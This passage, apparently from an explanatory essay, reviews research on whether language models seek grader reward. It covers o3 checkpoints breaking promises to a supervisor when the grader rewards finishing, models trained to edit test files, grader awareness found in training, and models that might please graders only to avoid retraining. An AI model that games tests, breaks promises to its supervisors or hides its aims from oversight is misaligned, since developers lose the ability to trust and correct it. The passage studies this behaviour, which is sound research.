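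This comes close to Turner's choice between reward and the task, but there is another explanation. A model given two conflicting requests has to guess which one to follow, and in training the grader's version of the task always counted, so the model may have read the reward field as the real instruction. The researchers say the results are tricky to interpret, but show which reading a model leans towards and how this changes with training.

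The same trend appears outside this small test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee a task. They report that metagaming increased over part of o3's reinforcement learning in alignment tests, capability tests and games. As a reader of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* pointed out, they had also seen reasoning about reward increase when safety-trained models received further capability training, though they hadn't studied this in depth.

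A model can think about a grader without cheating. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in the critical essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training environments over the same period, and that metagaming does no harm in itself.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A capable model may take a hint in the prompt for a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 recognised a conflict between a grader and a user as a test, and so gave the user's version. They therefore trained the information into the model, in four steps.

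1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a fictional world. In this world, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insists on honesty.
2. The researchers train a copy of the model they are studying on these documents.
3. They train another copy on documents in which the grader and the leadership have swapped preferences.
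4. They give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what the grader and the leadership prefer, not how an AI responds, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers needed two opposed parties because their early experiments with one had failed. A model that learned one party's preferences often generalised them to the other parties.

In the main honesty test, a coding agent must promise its supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and then finds it needs the tool to finish. Højmark and colleagues ran each copy about 300 times and counted the broken promises.

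| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise more often in the left-hand column, and the gap between the columns grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. If it had aimed only at finishing the task, or had a fixed habit, it would have broken the promise about equally often in both columns. If it had mainly followed the leadership, it would have done so more often in the right-hand column. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

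They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Some styles are nearly universal to begin with, which leaves their rates little room to move, so the researchers compared log-odds:

Δ = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader prefers it and the rival party doesn't, and p₂ is how often it uses the style when their preferences are swapped. A positive Δ means the model follows the grader's preference more than the rival's. On this scale, the gap in broken promises is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

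Across four checkpoints and 14 coding evaluations, the average Δ rose whether the grader was set against the leadership, users or a fictional EU law. The gaps changed much less when the researchers set those three against one another. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, these gaps should have grown too. The rise in Δ was clear on short Python problems and on the promise task, but the results were mixed on two other evaluations.

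To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify that party. It could for the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations, perhaps because the training hadn't worked well. The method may therefore exaggerate the grader's influence in any single model, for instance if the documents about the grader are more convincing. Such a bias would not explain why the grader's influence grew from one checkpoint to the next, since all the checkpoints were trained on the same documents.

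A further experiment tested whether learning to cheat makes a model more sensitive to graders. It used two openly available models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. For one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit of doing so doesn't explain the change well. Training that reinforces reward hacking can apparently change a model's motive, even if the hacking itself may not reveal what that motive is.

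These experiments are better evidence of reward-seeking than any amount of cheating, because they change what the model believes the grader rewards while keeping the task the same. But the trend comes from one training run of one family of models, before any safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training may also have changed more than the intended beliefs.

They also don't refute Turner's prediction. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task, which is close to choosing reward without the task. But it didn't touch the grader or its records, and the prediction requires an attempt to influence the signal. Turner's 2022 definition depends only on the agent's choices, and by that definition the late checkpoint comes close to being a reward optimiser, at least on these tasks.

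### Why reward-seeking might grow

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as developers do more reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader will reward helps a model score well across varied tasks. More capable models also have better situational awareness and can discover this strategy sooner. Turner partly conceded the point about varied tasks in 2022, and he has less reason to resist it now that he accepts that pretrained models have a concept of reward.

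Penalising the behaviour may not help much, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward, and does it, earns at least as much reward as one that does what its developers want. The first model earns more when the grader makes mistakes, as in the example of the pen in the bin.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, Anthropic located an internal representation of the grader. Suppressing it changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward. Fable 5 evidently had some representation of its grader and used it to score better, although Mikulik had argued in 2019 that a policy is unlikely to pursue reward because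 reward isn't among its inputs.

### A means or an end

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking whether it seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model with some other aim might please its graders so that developers don't retrain it. The two kinds could behave identically in every test described here, but once nobody could retrain them, the model with another aim would have no reason to keep pleasing its graders.

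Readers of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagreed about which kind of model the late o3 checkpoint was. One thought it probably cared about reward within each task and little else, because a model with a hidden long-term plan would be foolish to openly act on a reward hint. One of the researchers replied that such a model would risk very little, because developers rarely respond to this sort of misbehaviour with training drastic enough to remove a deeper aim, and the checkpoint had not yet been trained to appear well behaved.

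The researcher didn't believe that this checkpoint was secretly pursuing a long-term goal, because it wasn't capable enough to carry out long tasks. But there was no reliable way to check. The obvious method was to ask the model about its motives, but almost any question about reward led it to produce pages of reasoning about what the questioner wanted to hear.
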